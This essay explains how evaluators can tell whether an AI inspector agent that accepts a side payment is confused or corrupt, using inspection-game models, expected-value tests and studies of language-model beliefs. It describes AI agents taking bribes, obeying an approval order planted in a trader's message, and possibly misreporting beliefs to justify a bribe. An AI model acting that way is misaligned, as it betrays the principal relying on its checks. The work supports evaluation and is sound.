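# Incoherence or corruption: how to tell why an AI inspector accepted a side payment

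## Inspectors, offers and what an inspection is worth

An AI inspector is an artificial agent that decides, on someone else's behalf, whether to check, pass or punish another party. Customs officers, tax auditors and safety inspectors do this work, and software now does some of it too. Like a human inspector, an AI inspector may deal with someone who would rather pay than be searched.

Suppose an AI agent guards a checkpoint in a simulated trading game. A trader arrives with a closed cargo and offers the agent 3 points to let it through. The agent takes the points and lets the cargo pass unopened.

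The agent may have accepted the payment out of incoherence, meaning that it misjudged the situation. Perhaps it had no consistent estimate of what a search would bring or how likely the cargo was to hold contraband, and on another run with the same facts it would have turned down 3 points and then settled for 1. The acceptance may instead have been corruption, meaning that the agent correctly judged 3 points for doing nothing to be a good deal and took it although its job was to keep contraband out. Some acceptances are neither, for instance when the agent's instructions allow it to take payments.

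An evaluator who sees only that the inspector let a trader through cannot tell whether the inspector was confused or corrupt. Clearer odds and better arithmetic would help a confused inspector, but they would make a corrupt one shrewder about which bribes to take. A confused inspector's errors are scattered and some affect honest traders, while a corrupt inspector errs in favor of those who pay. The traders most willing to pay are likely to be those with the most to hide.

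### The parties and the stakes

Three parties have a stake in an inspection. The inspector decides whether to search. The inspected party, here the trader, knows what is in the cargo and may have broken a rule. The inspector acts for the principal and has to enforce the principal's rules. The principal may be a government, a company, or the developer who deployed the agent, and is seldom present at the inspection, which gives the trader an opportunity to make an offer. A side payment is anything of value that the inspected party offers the inspector outside the terms the principal has set. A side payment meant to buy leniency is a bribe.

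A payoff is a number that records how good an outcome is for one party, in points or money. Since the inspector cannot see into the cargo, it has to weigh each possible payoff of an action by its probability, and the resulting average is the action's expected value. Suppose a find earns the inspector 8 points, an empty search loses it 2, and it believes there is a 25% chance that the cargo holds contraband. The expected value of a search is then 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5 points, so a certain payment of 1 point is better if only points matter. But an offer may be a reason for the inspector to raise its estimate of the chance of contraband, because a trader with an empty cargo has less reason to pay.

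### What a payment is to a language model

A language-model agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. A developer writes a prompt that sets out the agent's role, the rules and the current situation. The model writes back a decision, and the surrounding software carries it out, for example by opening a cargo or paying an invoice. The software then adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats.

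An AI inspector can't be handed cash, so what counts as a payment depends on the set-up. Often it is points, which the game software adds up and shows to the model. Points can sway the agent if its instructions are to collect them, or if its earlier training rewarded high scores.

A payment can also be a resource for the agent to spend. In *SocialGym* (2026), a set of games for language models, a merchant pays an accepted bribe out of its gold. Models playing the sheriff searched bribed and unbribed bags about equally often. Some agents outside games handle real resources. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases, while the companies that run them are still working out how much authority software should have.

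A payment can also consist only of words, as when a prompt promises the agent 500 dollars that no one will ever transfer. The promise may still alter the decision because it is part of the text the model continues. An evaluator has to know which kind of payment was offered before interpreting an acceptance. If the developer told the agent to maximise points, an agent that takes points may just be following that instruction. Responding to an empty promise gains the agent nothing, and the choice may show only how it handles text of that sort.

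### Enforcement work that AI already does

AI inspectors commonly check the work of other AI agents. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) placed language-model agents in simulated governments, in roles such as treasury, central bank and parliament. A separate language model then checked 28,112 transcript segments for rule-breaking. For each segment, it recorded whether it detected corruption, how severe the corruption was and how confident it was in that judgement. Only segments above fixed thresholds counted. The model agreed substantially with people who independently marked 200 of the segments, though it flagged slightly fewer than they did. Vedanta and Kumaraguru still recommend human review before anyone acts on such a score in a serious matter.

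AI is closer to real use in public procurement, the buying of goods and services by governments. In February 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies called for AI in public tendering. Zhu (2026), in *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness*, reported that selected provinces and cities were to start using AI that year to inspect bidding documents, assist evaluations and identify bid rigging. According to *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the agencies also want the systems to supervise the decisions of the committees that review tenders.

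*AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, records a precedent. An AI system flagged possible misconduct in several tenders, and investigators followed the leads to Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets. According to The Standard, Feng had acted as a middleman, accepting hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to pay off members of review committees. The committee members, for whom the side payments were intended, held the inspector's position.

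In the United States, the use of AI to evaluate bids is ahead of the rules. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) notes that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use it.

In the Chinese cases, the software mostly supplies leads and recommendations, while people make the arrests and award the contracts. This limits what a bribed system could do by itself, but there is still a reason to bribe one, because a dishonest bidder benefits when the software doesn't flag a bid, just as a smuggler benefits when cargo isn't opened. A local anti-corruption official in Zhejiang explained that there were too many tenders for staff to look at every project, so a case the software doesn't flag may well go unreviewed.

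### The basic inspection game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has dealt with inspectors since the 1960s. The early work concerned arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Later authors applied the same models to tax inspection, auditing and environmental protection. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) give the simplest version in *Inspection and crime prevention*. An individual chooses whether to break a rule, an inspector chooses whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice first.

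| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual violates** | individual −1, inspector +1 | individual +2, inspector −2 |
| **Individual complies** | individual 0, inspector −1 | individual 0, inspector 0 |

A pure strategy is a fixed choice of one action. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because one player can always gain by switching. If the individual violates and the inspector inspects, the individual would do better to comply. If the individual complies and the inspector inspects, the inspector gains a point by not inspecting. If the individual complies and the inspector does not inspect, the individual gets 2 instead of 0 by violating. If the individual violates and the inspector does not inspect, the inspector gains by inspecting.

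The game has an equilibrium only if both players randomise. Suppose the individual violates with probability p and the inspector inspects with probability q. Inspecting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the inspector and not inspecting is worth −2p, so the inspector is indifferent at p = 1/4. Violating is worth 2 − 3q to the individual and complying is worth 0, so the individual is indifferent at q = 2/3. In equilibrium, the individual violates a quarter of the time and the inspector inspects two-thirds of the time.

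A capable inspector lets a third of cargoes through unopened even when nobody offers it a bribe, so one unopened cargo is very weak evidence of a fault. An evaluator needs to know how often the same inspector passes cargoes when it has been offered nothing.

Kolokoltsov and colleagues also analyze a general version, in which an inspection costs c and catches a violator with probability λ, and a violator gains a profit l if not caught and pays a fine f if caught. The equilibrium rate of violation is c / (λ(l + f)), so a larger fine reduces violations. In an earlier model by Tsebelis, which they cite, a larger penalty doesn't change the crime rate, only how often the authorities inspect. The results differ because in the general version the inspector receives the fine. A larger fine therefore makes an inspection worth more to the inspector, who stays indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting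 only if violations become rarer.

An early model in this literature, by Maschler, includes side payments. A violator whom an inspection would expose can escape by paying between zero and the full penalty. The amount is a parameter of the model, so the players do not negotiate it.

### The Sheriff game

*Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019) adapts the board game *Sheriff of Nottingham* into a game centered on bargaining. A smuggler secretly loads some number of illegal items, possibly none. The smuggler then offers the sheriff a bribe in each of a set number of rounds, and the sheriff says whether it would accept. Only the last round counts. If the sheriff accepts in that round, it receives the bribe and the cargo passes. If it searches the cargo and finds illegal items, the smuggler pays it a fine for each one. If it finds none, it compensates the smuggler.

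*Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2021) used a small variant to test learning algorithms. The smuggler can load up to three illegal items, each worth 1 point if it gets through. Bribes run from 0 to 3 in whole points, and the last of four rounds is binding. The fine is 2 points per item, and the sheriff loses 3 points for a needless search. The payoffs are as follows, where b is the bribe offered in the final round.

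| Illegal items in the cargo | Cargo passes: smuggler | Cargo passes: inspector | Inspector searches: smuggler | Inspector searches: inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −b | b | +3 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 − b | b | −2 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 − b | b | −4 | +4 |
| 3 | 3 − b | b | −6 | +6 |

The agent at the checkpoint accepted 3 points instead of searching. This was more than a search would have earned it if the cargo was empty or held one item, but less if it held two or three. Whether accepting was a good bet depends on how likely the agent thought each cargo was. The offer is hard to interpret as evidence about the cargo, because a smuggler who pays 3 points makes no profit even on a full load and only avoids the fine, while a trader with nothing to hide would prefer a search, which would earn the trader 3 points.

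The first three rounds change no payoffs, but they can affect the result. Farina and colleagues studied versions in which a mediator privately advises both players, each item is worth 5 and bribes are capped at 2. With up to five items and one round of bargaining, the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff gave the smuggler 2.28 points and the sheriff 1.26. Adding a second round raised these payoffs to 8 and 2. The extra offer works as a password, which the mediator reveals only to a smuggler who loaded the recommended cargo. The sheriff searches if the smuggler offers a wrong number. A "yes" in an early round can therefore be part of an exchange of signals, and only the inspector's answer in the last round is binding.

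The rules limit what an acceptance can show about motive because the sheriff cannot pass a cargo and decline the money. An inspector that wanted to be lenient for some other reason, or that thought a search too risky, would still collect the bribe.

The Sheriff game also has no principal. In the basic inspection game, the inspector loses 2 points for a missed violation, so its payoff, called a role payoff, already includes the harm to whoever made the rule. The Sheriff table lists only the inspector's own payoff, meaning what it gains or loses itself, and it loses nothing when three items are smuggled past it. The two players' payoffs add up to zero after a search and to the value of the smuggled goods when the cargo passes. Farina and colleagues therefore describe the ideal result for the pair as one where the smuggler brings in goods and the sheriff takes the bribe. Under these rules a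 bribe is a legal move, and accepting it betrays nobody. The agent at the checkpoint can be called corrupt only if its instructions give it a duty that the payoffs leave out.

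## What counts as incoherence and what counts as corruption

Suppose the developer of the checkpoint agent adds a line to its prompt telling it to refuse all payments from traders. The points at stake and the agent's arithmetic stay the same, so taking 3 points because it expects less from a search is still a sensible choice. But that choice, which broke no rule before, is now a breach of duty.

An evaluator has to judge coherence and duty separately. An agent's choices are coherent if one stable payoff could explain them all, even if they violate the agent's duty to do what its principal requires.

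### Four kinds of acceptance

An acceptance is incoherent if it belongs to a pattern of choices that no stable payoff explains, given what the inspector believes. The evaluator has to list the candidate payoffs before looking at the choices, because someone can always invent a payoff afterwards that fits the pattern. A short list would contain the inspector's own payoff, its role payoff and its relative payoff, which is its own payoff minus that of the party it inspects.

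An acceptance is corrupt if the inspector makes it because it pays, in breach of its duty to the principal.

| | The inspector has a duty to refuse | The rules allow payments |
|---|---|---|
| **A stable payoff explains the choices** | A customs agent under orders to refuse payments takes every offer worth more to it than a search. | A player in the Sheriff game takes every bribe worth more to it than a search. |
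| **No stable payoff explains the choices** | The customs agent takes 1 point from one trader and refuses 3 from another whose cargo it thinks equally suspicious. | A Sheriff player takes a bribe of 1 for a bag it believes empty, then turns down 2 for a similar bag and loses 3 points on the search. |

*SocialGym* has players who may belong in the top right cell. As sheriff, GPT-5-mini searched 20% of bribed bags and 36% of the others. A paid bribe brought the sheriff 3.96 gold on average and an inspection brought 3.16, so a sheriff who wants gold has reason to take the bribe, and the rules allow it. But the game ranks players by gold, and a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff, so the bribe looks worse for a sheriff who wants to finish ahead. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, searched 84% of bribed bags and came first in this game. GPT-5-mini's choices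 fit a sheriff who wants more gold, and Qwen3-1.7B's fit one who wants more gold than the other players. These figures are averages, though, and either model may have chosen inconsistently from bag to bag.

The customs agent in the bottom left cell can be both incoherent and corrupt. If it never passes a suspicious cargo for free, it passes them because it is paid, even though its prices make no sense. Likewise, a human official who sells favors too cheaply is still corrupt.

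### Contradiction across cases and variation across runs

An inspector's choices can contradict one another across cases, or they can vary when an evaluator reruns the same case. If the customs agent takes the 1 point and refuses the 3 points in all of a hundred runs, its choices don't vary, but they still contradict each other because every payoff on the list rises with the payment. Economists have formal axioms for finding such contradictions in larger sets of choices.

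An inspector's decisions can also vary without contradicting each other. In the basic inspection game, the inspector randomizes in equilibrium, so its decisions differ from run to run even though one stable payoff explains them all.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from such variation. They began with a standard decomposition from statistics:

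error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of single answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, with both totals taken over a set of questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes on every run and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. For an inspector that should refuse an offer, we can count each acceptance as 1 and each refusal as 0. If it accepts in a fraction *a* of its runs, its mean squared error is *a*, its bias² is *a*² and its variance is *a*(1 − *a*). Its error-incoherence is the variance divided by the mean squared error, which is 1 − *a*. An inspector that accepts in 90% of runs therefore scores 0.1, and one that accepts in 5% scores 0.95.

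For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version for probabilities:

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + mean of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the right answer, f is the set of probabilities the model gives to the options on one run, and f̄ is an average of f over all runs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The term with y corresponds to bias², and the other term is the variance. Two alternative versions gave qualitatively similar results.

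The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and repairing real software. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Models also reason longer on harder questions, so length may not be the cause of the incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues did hold difficulty fixed in one comparison. They split each question's runs at the median length, and the longer runs were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate.

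Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and on easy questions their remaining errors were less incoherent. But on the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a procedure for minimizing a function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Averaging should also make a wavering inspector more consistent, but it would not correct one that takes the bribe every time.

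RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that error-incoherence can be high when the error is tiny, and that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The customs agent that always takes 1 point and always refuses 3 would likewise score 0 on this measure. In replies to the post, the researchers conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and explained that consistent scheming would show up as bias.

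High bias can mean corruption or steady misjudgement, since an inspector that always underestimates the odds of contraband would also have high bias. A corrupt inspector can also have low bias. One that accepts the payment in 5% of runs scores 0.95 for error-incoherence, even if it passes the cargo only when the trader pays.

### Misuse of office

Economists usually define corruption in terms of office and gain. Rose-Ackerman (2008), in *Corruption*, defines it as "the misuse of public office for private gain", which leaves open what counts as misuse. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, define it as officials selling government property for personal gain. They count a business license as property, so permission to pass a checkpoint would count too.

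In *Corruption*, Banerjee, Mullainathan and Hanna (2012) define corruption as an official breaking a rule for private gain, so the same act can be corrupt in one place and not in another. In the United States and India, for instance, a citizen can pay a fee to get a passport faster, but the same payment would be corrupt in a country whose law has no such fee. With this definition, an evaluator doesn't need to make a moral argument, but it excludes some doubtful conduct. If an official with the final say over a contract sells it to a nephew and no rule forbids the sale, it doesn't count as corruption. Likewise, an AI inspector whose prompt never mentions payments could accept them without being corrupt under this definition.

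Where the prompt has gaps, the program's purpose is a better guide. *Corruption & Purity* (Rose-Ackerman, 2018) describes a corrupt official as one who acts in his or her own interest in a way that undermines the program's aims. An agent that sells passage through a customs post undermines the post's aims whether or not its prompt prohibits bribery. The evaluator then needs to know the principal's aims, which are easier to identify for a customs post than for a general-purpose assistant.

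Rose-Ackerman excludes waste, poor administration and technical mistakes from corruption. She also distinguishes how a decision is made from how it turns out. If a ruler picks projects for the bribes they bring, the deals are corrupt even if the projects happen to be good. By the same reasoning, an inspector that sells passage in breach of its duty is corrupt even if the cargo turns out to be empty.

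### Whether an AI can gain anything

"Private gain" is harder to apply to an AI inspector, which has no use for money. Rose-Ackerman writes of "personal material benefit", and points in a game hardly qualify. Banerjee and colleagues count gains of every kind, but a gain must still be good for the official, and it is unclear what would be good for a language model.

A purely functional definition avoids the problem by counting as gain whatever the inspector consistently acts to get. If an agent lets suspicious cargo through for points, and lets more through for more points, then points are its gain, whether or not it feels anything. An evaluator can test this by changing the offer. The principal also has a practical reason to care, since contraband does the same harm whatever happened inside the inspector, and removing the payments will help only if they caused the inspector to let it through.

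Philp (2015) discusses a definition with a similar structure, in which an agent betrays the principal's interests in pursuit of its own. Philp worries that such a definition brings in unnoticed assumptions about self-interest. Self-interest may be a fair working assumption for human officials, but the evaluator has to demonstrate it for a language model.

There are good reasons to resist the functional definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption*, corruption is fundamentally a moral matter, and the causal theory it sets out assumes that only humans have minds and moral agency. Miller (2023), in *Notes to Corruption*, concedes that higher mammals or Martians might be exceptions but sets them aside. Some philosophers reject the restriction to humans and treat organizations as moral agents. On their view, the Lockheed Corporation itself, and not only its managers,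 was responsible for bribing the Japanese government.

Anti-corruption campaigners have tended to focus on the people who misuse AI. Transparency International's *The corruption risks of artificial intelligence* uses "corrupt AI" to mean the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain. Its *Bribes for bias* gives the example of someone who alters a procurement system's code to steer contracts to cronies. In that case, whoever ordered the change is corrupt, and calling the software corrupt would draw attention away from them.

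The functional definition is also too broad. A coin-operated turnstile at a customs post would let through everyone who paid and no one else, which would defeat the purpose of the post, yet nobody would think the turnstile corrupt. The definition needs to require that the inspector can follow the rule it breaks. An agent that searches suspicious cargo when nobody pays, and passes it when somebody does, meets that requirement.

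Some philosophers don't require personal gain for corruption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions police officers who fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice, corrupting their office without profiting from it. It also reports a definition by Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti, under which public officials are corrupt if they use their office to pursue an agenda that does not fit its mandate. An AI could meet a version of this definition without wanting anything for itself. But the definition would treat an inspector that lets illegal medicine through out of pity the same as one that lets things through for money, though only the second would stop if the payments stopped.

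The functional definition with its added condition is the most useful for diagnosis. It leaves open whether an AI can deserve blame, and the people who built, instructed or bribed the inspector are still responsible for what they did.

### Other reasons to accept

An inspector may let a paying trader through for reasons that are neither confusion nor corruption.

| Explanation | Why the cargo passes |
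|---|---|
| Permission | The principal's rules allow the payment. |
| False belief | The inspector is wrong about the cargo or about the rules. |
| Gratitude | The trader gave the inspector something earlier. |
| Pity or principle | The inspector thinks leniency is right. |
| Obedience | The trader's message contains an order to let the cargo pass. |
| Habit | Accepting brought rewards in the past. |
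| Badly chosen goal | The principal told the inspector to maximize its own score. |
| Tampering | Someone altered the inspector's code. |

A false belief about the cargo does not excuse the inspector. Suppose it gains 8 points for finding contraband and loses 2 for an empty search. It believes the chance of contraband is 5%, but the chance is actually 60%. It expects to lose 1.5 points by searching, so it accepts a side payment of 1 point, although the true expected value of a search was 4 points. The choice is coherent because the inspector valued the search correctly given its belief. It is also corrupt because the inspector wanted the payment itself and had orders to refuse it.

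Acting on a false belief about the rules is different from corruption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police officer who submits inadmissible evidence because a senior officer said it was admissible. The officer damages the legal process but is not corrupt, since he could not reasonably have known better. An agent that accepts a payment because a convincing forged notice describes it as an official fee is in much the same position.

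Gifts are harder to classify. The Encyclopedia notes that one free hamburger does not usually corrupt a police officer, but a regular supply might, if the restaurant got round-the-clock protection as a result and the owner had intended this. An inspector that passes a cargo because the trader once gave it 3 points earns nothing more by doing so. It breaches its duty out of gratitude, and the breach becomes corrupt if the inspector is also trying to get another gift. An evaluator who suspects gratitude can add a payoff for returning favors to the list beforehand, and the inspector's choices may then prove coherent.

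An inspector that approves cargo out of obedience isn't acting for gain. A trader's offer can include an instruction such as "approve this cargo", and a model that follows the most recent instruction it reads would have approved the cargo without the money. This is a security problem for the principal, because any trader who discovers it can get through without paying.

Habit is the hardest of these to tell from corruption. A model trained on games where accepting offers raised its score may keep accepting them when there is no score. It gains nothing by this, so the acceptance is not corrupt in the functional sense. Human corruption is typically habitual too, according to the Encyclopedia, but a corrupt official usually still receives the money. While the payments continue, habit and present gain lead to the same decision, so an evaluator can tell them apart only by experiment.

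If an agent is told to maximize its own score, taking a side payment may not break any rule. Banerjee and colleagues imagine a government that gives a purchasing officer a fixed budget and lets her keep whatever she saves. She may pocket more than a corrupt colleague would, but she does so legally. An agent whose only instruction is to collect points is in the same position when it takes a bribe.

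Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers intended. If the same division applies to prompts, the agent that collects points as instructed has followed its objective, and the fault lies with the developer for choosing the wrong goal. Many prompts, however, tell an inspector both to score highly and to keep contraband out. An agent that takes the bribe has then put the score first, and it is corrupt only if the principal had made clear that keeping contraband out takes priority.

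## The expected-value test

Before asking why an inspector took a payment, an evaluator can use the expected-value test to compare the payment with what the inspector could expect from a search, given what it believed about the cargo. If the payment was worth less, the inspector may have misjudged the deal. If it was worth more, taking it made sense, but may have been corrupt if the inspector had a duty to refuse.

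### Deriving the reservation bribe

An inspector with an offer in front of it can take the payment and pass the cargo, or refuse and search. If only its own payoff counts, taking a payment of b points is worth exactly b. The value of a search depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the cargo holds contraband given that the trader made this offer, F the fine the inspector collects if it finds contraband, and s the compensation it pays if the cargo is clean. A search brings F with probability p and costs s with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pF − (1 − p)s. Accepting is at least as good as searching when b is at least this large. The smallest such payment is the reservation bribe:

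b* = pF − (1 − p)s

*Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) gives a general version of the Sheriff game in which the smuggler pays a fixed fine per illegal item, so F is that fine times the number of items. An inspector that doesn't know the number can use the average fine over the illegal loads it thinks possible. In this version, the inspector gets 0 if it neither searches nor takes a bribe. A negative b* therefore means that the inspector does best to pass the cargo even without a bribe. Any payment it takes in that case is a bonus, since the cargo would have gone through anyway.

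### The offer as evidence

The probability p has to take the offer into account. Suppose a share π of all cargoes holds contraband, a smuggler makes this offer with probability m, and an honest trader makes it with probability k. Bayes' rule then gives

p = πm / (πm + (1 − π)k)

The offer raises the probability of contraband whenever smugglers are more likely than honest traders to make it.

In the small Sheriff game used by Morrill and colleagues, smugglers have far more reason to pay than honest traders. A smuggler with two illegal items loses 4 points in a search and keeps 2 − b if the cargo passes, so any bribe below 6 beats being searched. An honest trader would rather be searched, so it gains from offering a bribe only as a bluff, hoping the inspector will refuse. If honest traders never bluffed, every offer would come from a smuggler and a search would be worth 4 points to the inspector.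 The inspector should then refuse every bribe, since the rules cap bribes at 3.

Now suppose that a smuggler always carries two illegal items, that 85% of cargoes hold contraband when the trader makes an offer, and that 29% do when the trader makes none. (Both figures come from games that language models played.) The fine is 4 points and the compensation is 3, so a search is worth:

- after an offer, 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 3 = 2.95 points
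- without an offer, 0.29 × 4 − 0.71 × 3 = −0.97 points

An inspector that maximizes expected points should wave through a trader who offers nothing, search one who offers 1 or 2 points, and accept an offer of 3, which yields 0.05 more expected points than a search.

An inspector can do this arithmetic correctly and still go wrong by ignoring that an offer makes contraband more likely. If half of all traders make offers, 57% of all cargoes hold contraband. An inspector that used this figure for every trader would value a search at 0.99 points and sell passage for 1 point, giving up 1.95 points on average each time. An evaluator could spot the mistake by asking the inspector for the probability of contraband with and without the offer, since it would give the same answer to both.

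### One acceptance, three payoffs

How to judge the 3-point acceptance also depends on which payoff the inspector pursues. If it cares about its relative payoff, its own points minus the smuggler's, finding contraband puts it 8 points ahead, because it gains 4 and the smuggler loses 4. Searching a clean cargo puts it 6 behind. A search is worth 0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 6 = 5.9 on average. Accepting a bribe of b puts the inspector 2b ahead if the cargo is clean and 2b − 2 ahead if it holds contraband, for an average of 2b − 1.7. The two options are equal when b is 3.8.

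Under a role payoff, the inspector also bears the principal's loss from missed violations. If it loses 2 points for each illegal cargo it passes, accepting is worth b − 0.85 × 2 = b − 1.7. A search is still worth 2.95, so the reservation bribe is 4.65.

| Payoff | Value of a search | Value of accepting 3 points | Reservation bribe | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 2.95 | 3 | 2.95 | Accept |
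| Relative | 5.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | Refuse |
| Role, with a loss of 2 per illegal cargo passed | 2.95 | 1.3 | 4.65 | Refuse |

Accepting the same bribe is a good choice for an inspector that wants points and a mistake for one that wants to beat the smuggler or protect the principal. Refusals are also ambiguous. An inspector that only wants to finish ahead of the smuggler would refuse every bribe in this game and look honest, but it would accept 4 points if offered. Even under the role payoff, a large enough bribe would be worth accepting. To represent an absolute duty to refuse, the payoff must make the loss from accepting larger than any possible bribe.

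An offer of 2 points is more useful to an evaluator than an offer of 3. It is below all three reservation bribes, so accepting it is a mistake under every payoff in the table. The result also depends less on the inspector's exact estimate of the chance of contraband. If that estimate were 86% instead of 85%, a search would be worth 3.02 points, and refusing 3 points would be better even on the inspector's own payoff. Accepting 2 points would make sense on that payoff only if the estimate were about 71% or lower.

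The evaluator therefore needs to know the inspector's belief before inferring anything about its payoff. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this point about medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, where different weightings of errors can explain the same choice if the beliefs differ. They asked language models for the probability of a disease, separately asked for a diagnosis, and then calculated which weighting of errors best explained the diagnoses. All the models struggled to describe that weighting accurately when asked. An evaluator shouldn't expect an inspector to report its own payoff more accurately.

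### Running the test

The test has four steps:

1. Describe the case and the offer to the inspector, and ask for the probability of contraband without asking for a decision.
2. Compute the reservation bribe under each payoff on a list fixed in advance.
3. Give the same case to a fresh copy of the inspector, ask for a decision, and compare that decision with the reservation bribes. Repeat this many times.
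4. Change the offer, the fine and the probability one at a time, and check that acceptance moves the right way.

The table below starts from an inspector that wants points, thinks contraband 85% likely and has an offer of 2 points.

| Change | Reservation bribe | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | Refuse 2 |
| The offer rises to 3 | 2.95 | Accept 3 |
| The fine falls from 2 points per item to 1 | 1.25 | Accept 2 |
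| The probability falls to 60% | 1.2 | Accept 2 |

An inspector that takes the payment in all four cases isn't weighing the offer against the search, at least not with this payoff. It may be following a habit or an instruction in the trader's message.

Changing only the offer is difficult because a larger offer can also be stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose the inspector thinks contraband is 70% likely after an offer of 2 points and 90% likely after an offer of 3. Its reservation bribes are then 1.9 and 3.3, so it should accept the 2 points and refuse the 3. To avoid misreading this as a contradiction, the evaluator can ask for the inspector's probability at every offer, or state in the prompt a probability of contraband that applies to every offer.

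Several runs are necessary because language models choose partly at random. Yamin and colleagues' study of medical decisions used a standard economic model in which better options are more likely but not certain to win. Applied to an inspector, it gives

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b − b*)/β))

where β measures the noise in its choices. With a reservation bribe of 2.95 and β at 0.5, the inspector would accept 1 point in 2% of runs, 2 points in 13% and 3 points in 52%. A single acceptance of 2 points is therefore weak evidence of anything. The share of acceptances at each offer, which forms the inspector's acceptance curve, is much better evidence.

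### Checking the stated probability

The test depends on the probability the inspector gives, and a language model could produce a plausible number unrelated to its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two checks that require no assumptions about the model's preferences. They asked for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other.

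One check is whether the model used knowledge that it left out of its answer. Suppose an inspector gives the same probability of contraband for a hundred cargoes and searches half of them, and contraband turns out to be much more common in that half than in the half it passed. The inspector is then using information that its stated probability doesn't reflect. The other check is whether decisions shift steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises.

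The team ran both checks on four models in four areas of medical diagnosis. In all 16 combinations, the decisions carried information that the stated probabilities lacked, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by 5 to 6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. Decisions clearly moved the right way in nine combinations and the wrong way in one. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still pass both checks, which matters for an inspector that might understate the odds of contraband to justify taking a bribe.

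More recent models give better answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases involving kidney disease, the party game Werewolf or the results of social science experiments. They estimated a single underlying belief per case from the answers. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as a belief estimated from all the remaining answers. For weak models, it predicted them much less well. An evaluator can therefore put some trust in a single stated probability from a strong inspector, but should question a weak inspector in several ways.

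### Risk aversion, future offers and false beliefs

An inspector that dislikes risk will accept a bribe worth less than the expected value of a search, because the bribe is certain and the result of the search is not. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts points into how much the agent values them. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.2x), where x is the number of points, the reservation bribe in the example falls from 2.95 to about 2.1. A slightly more cautious inspector would take 2 points, and the test would wrongly mark this as an error if it assumed the inspector was indifferent to risk.

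Language models do show such caution. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each worth 1 dollar for success and a 1-dollar penalty for failure. For each contract, the model gave its chance of success and said whether it would accept. A model that cared only about average profit would accept at anything above 50%. The researchers found the threshold that best fitted each model's decisions and worked out its utility function from the fact that an agent at its threshold is indifferent:

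p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the model's profit so far and u is its utility. For a model with a threshold of 70%, for instance, the next dollar is worth three-sevenths as much as the dollar it might lose. All the models were risk-averse.

To allow for risk aversion, an evaluator can offer the inspector a choice between a certain payment and the same gamble without a trader or a cargo, with an 85% chance of winning 4 points and a 15% chance of losing 3. The smallest payment it prefers to the gamble is its reservation bribe with risk aversion included. If the inspector accepts less than this from a trader, risk aversion doesn't explain the decision. But the wording can affect the answer. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision as a probability threshold, as a set of costs and as a bet, and weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. The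 effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. The evaluator should therefore word the gamble and the inspection as similarly as possible.

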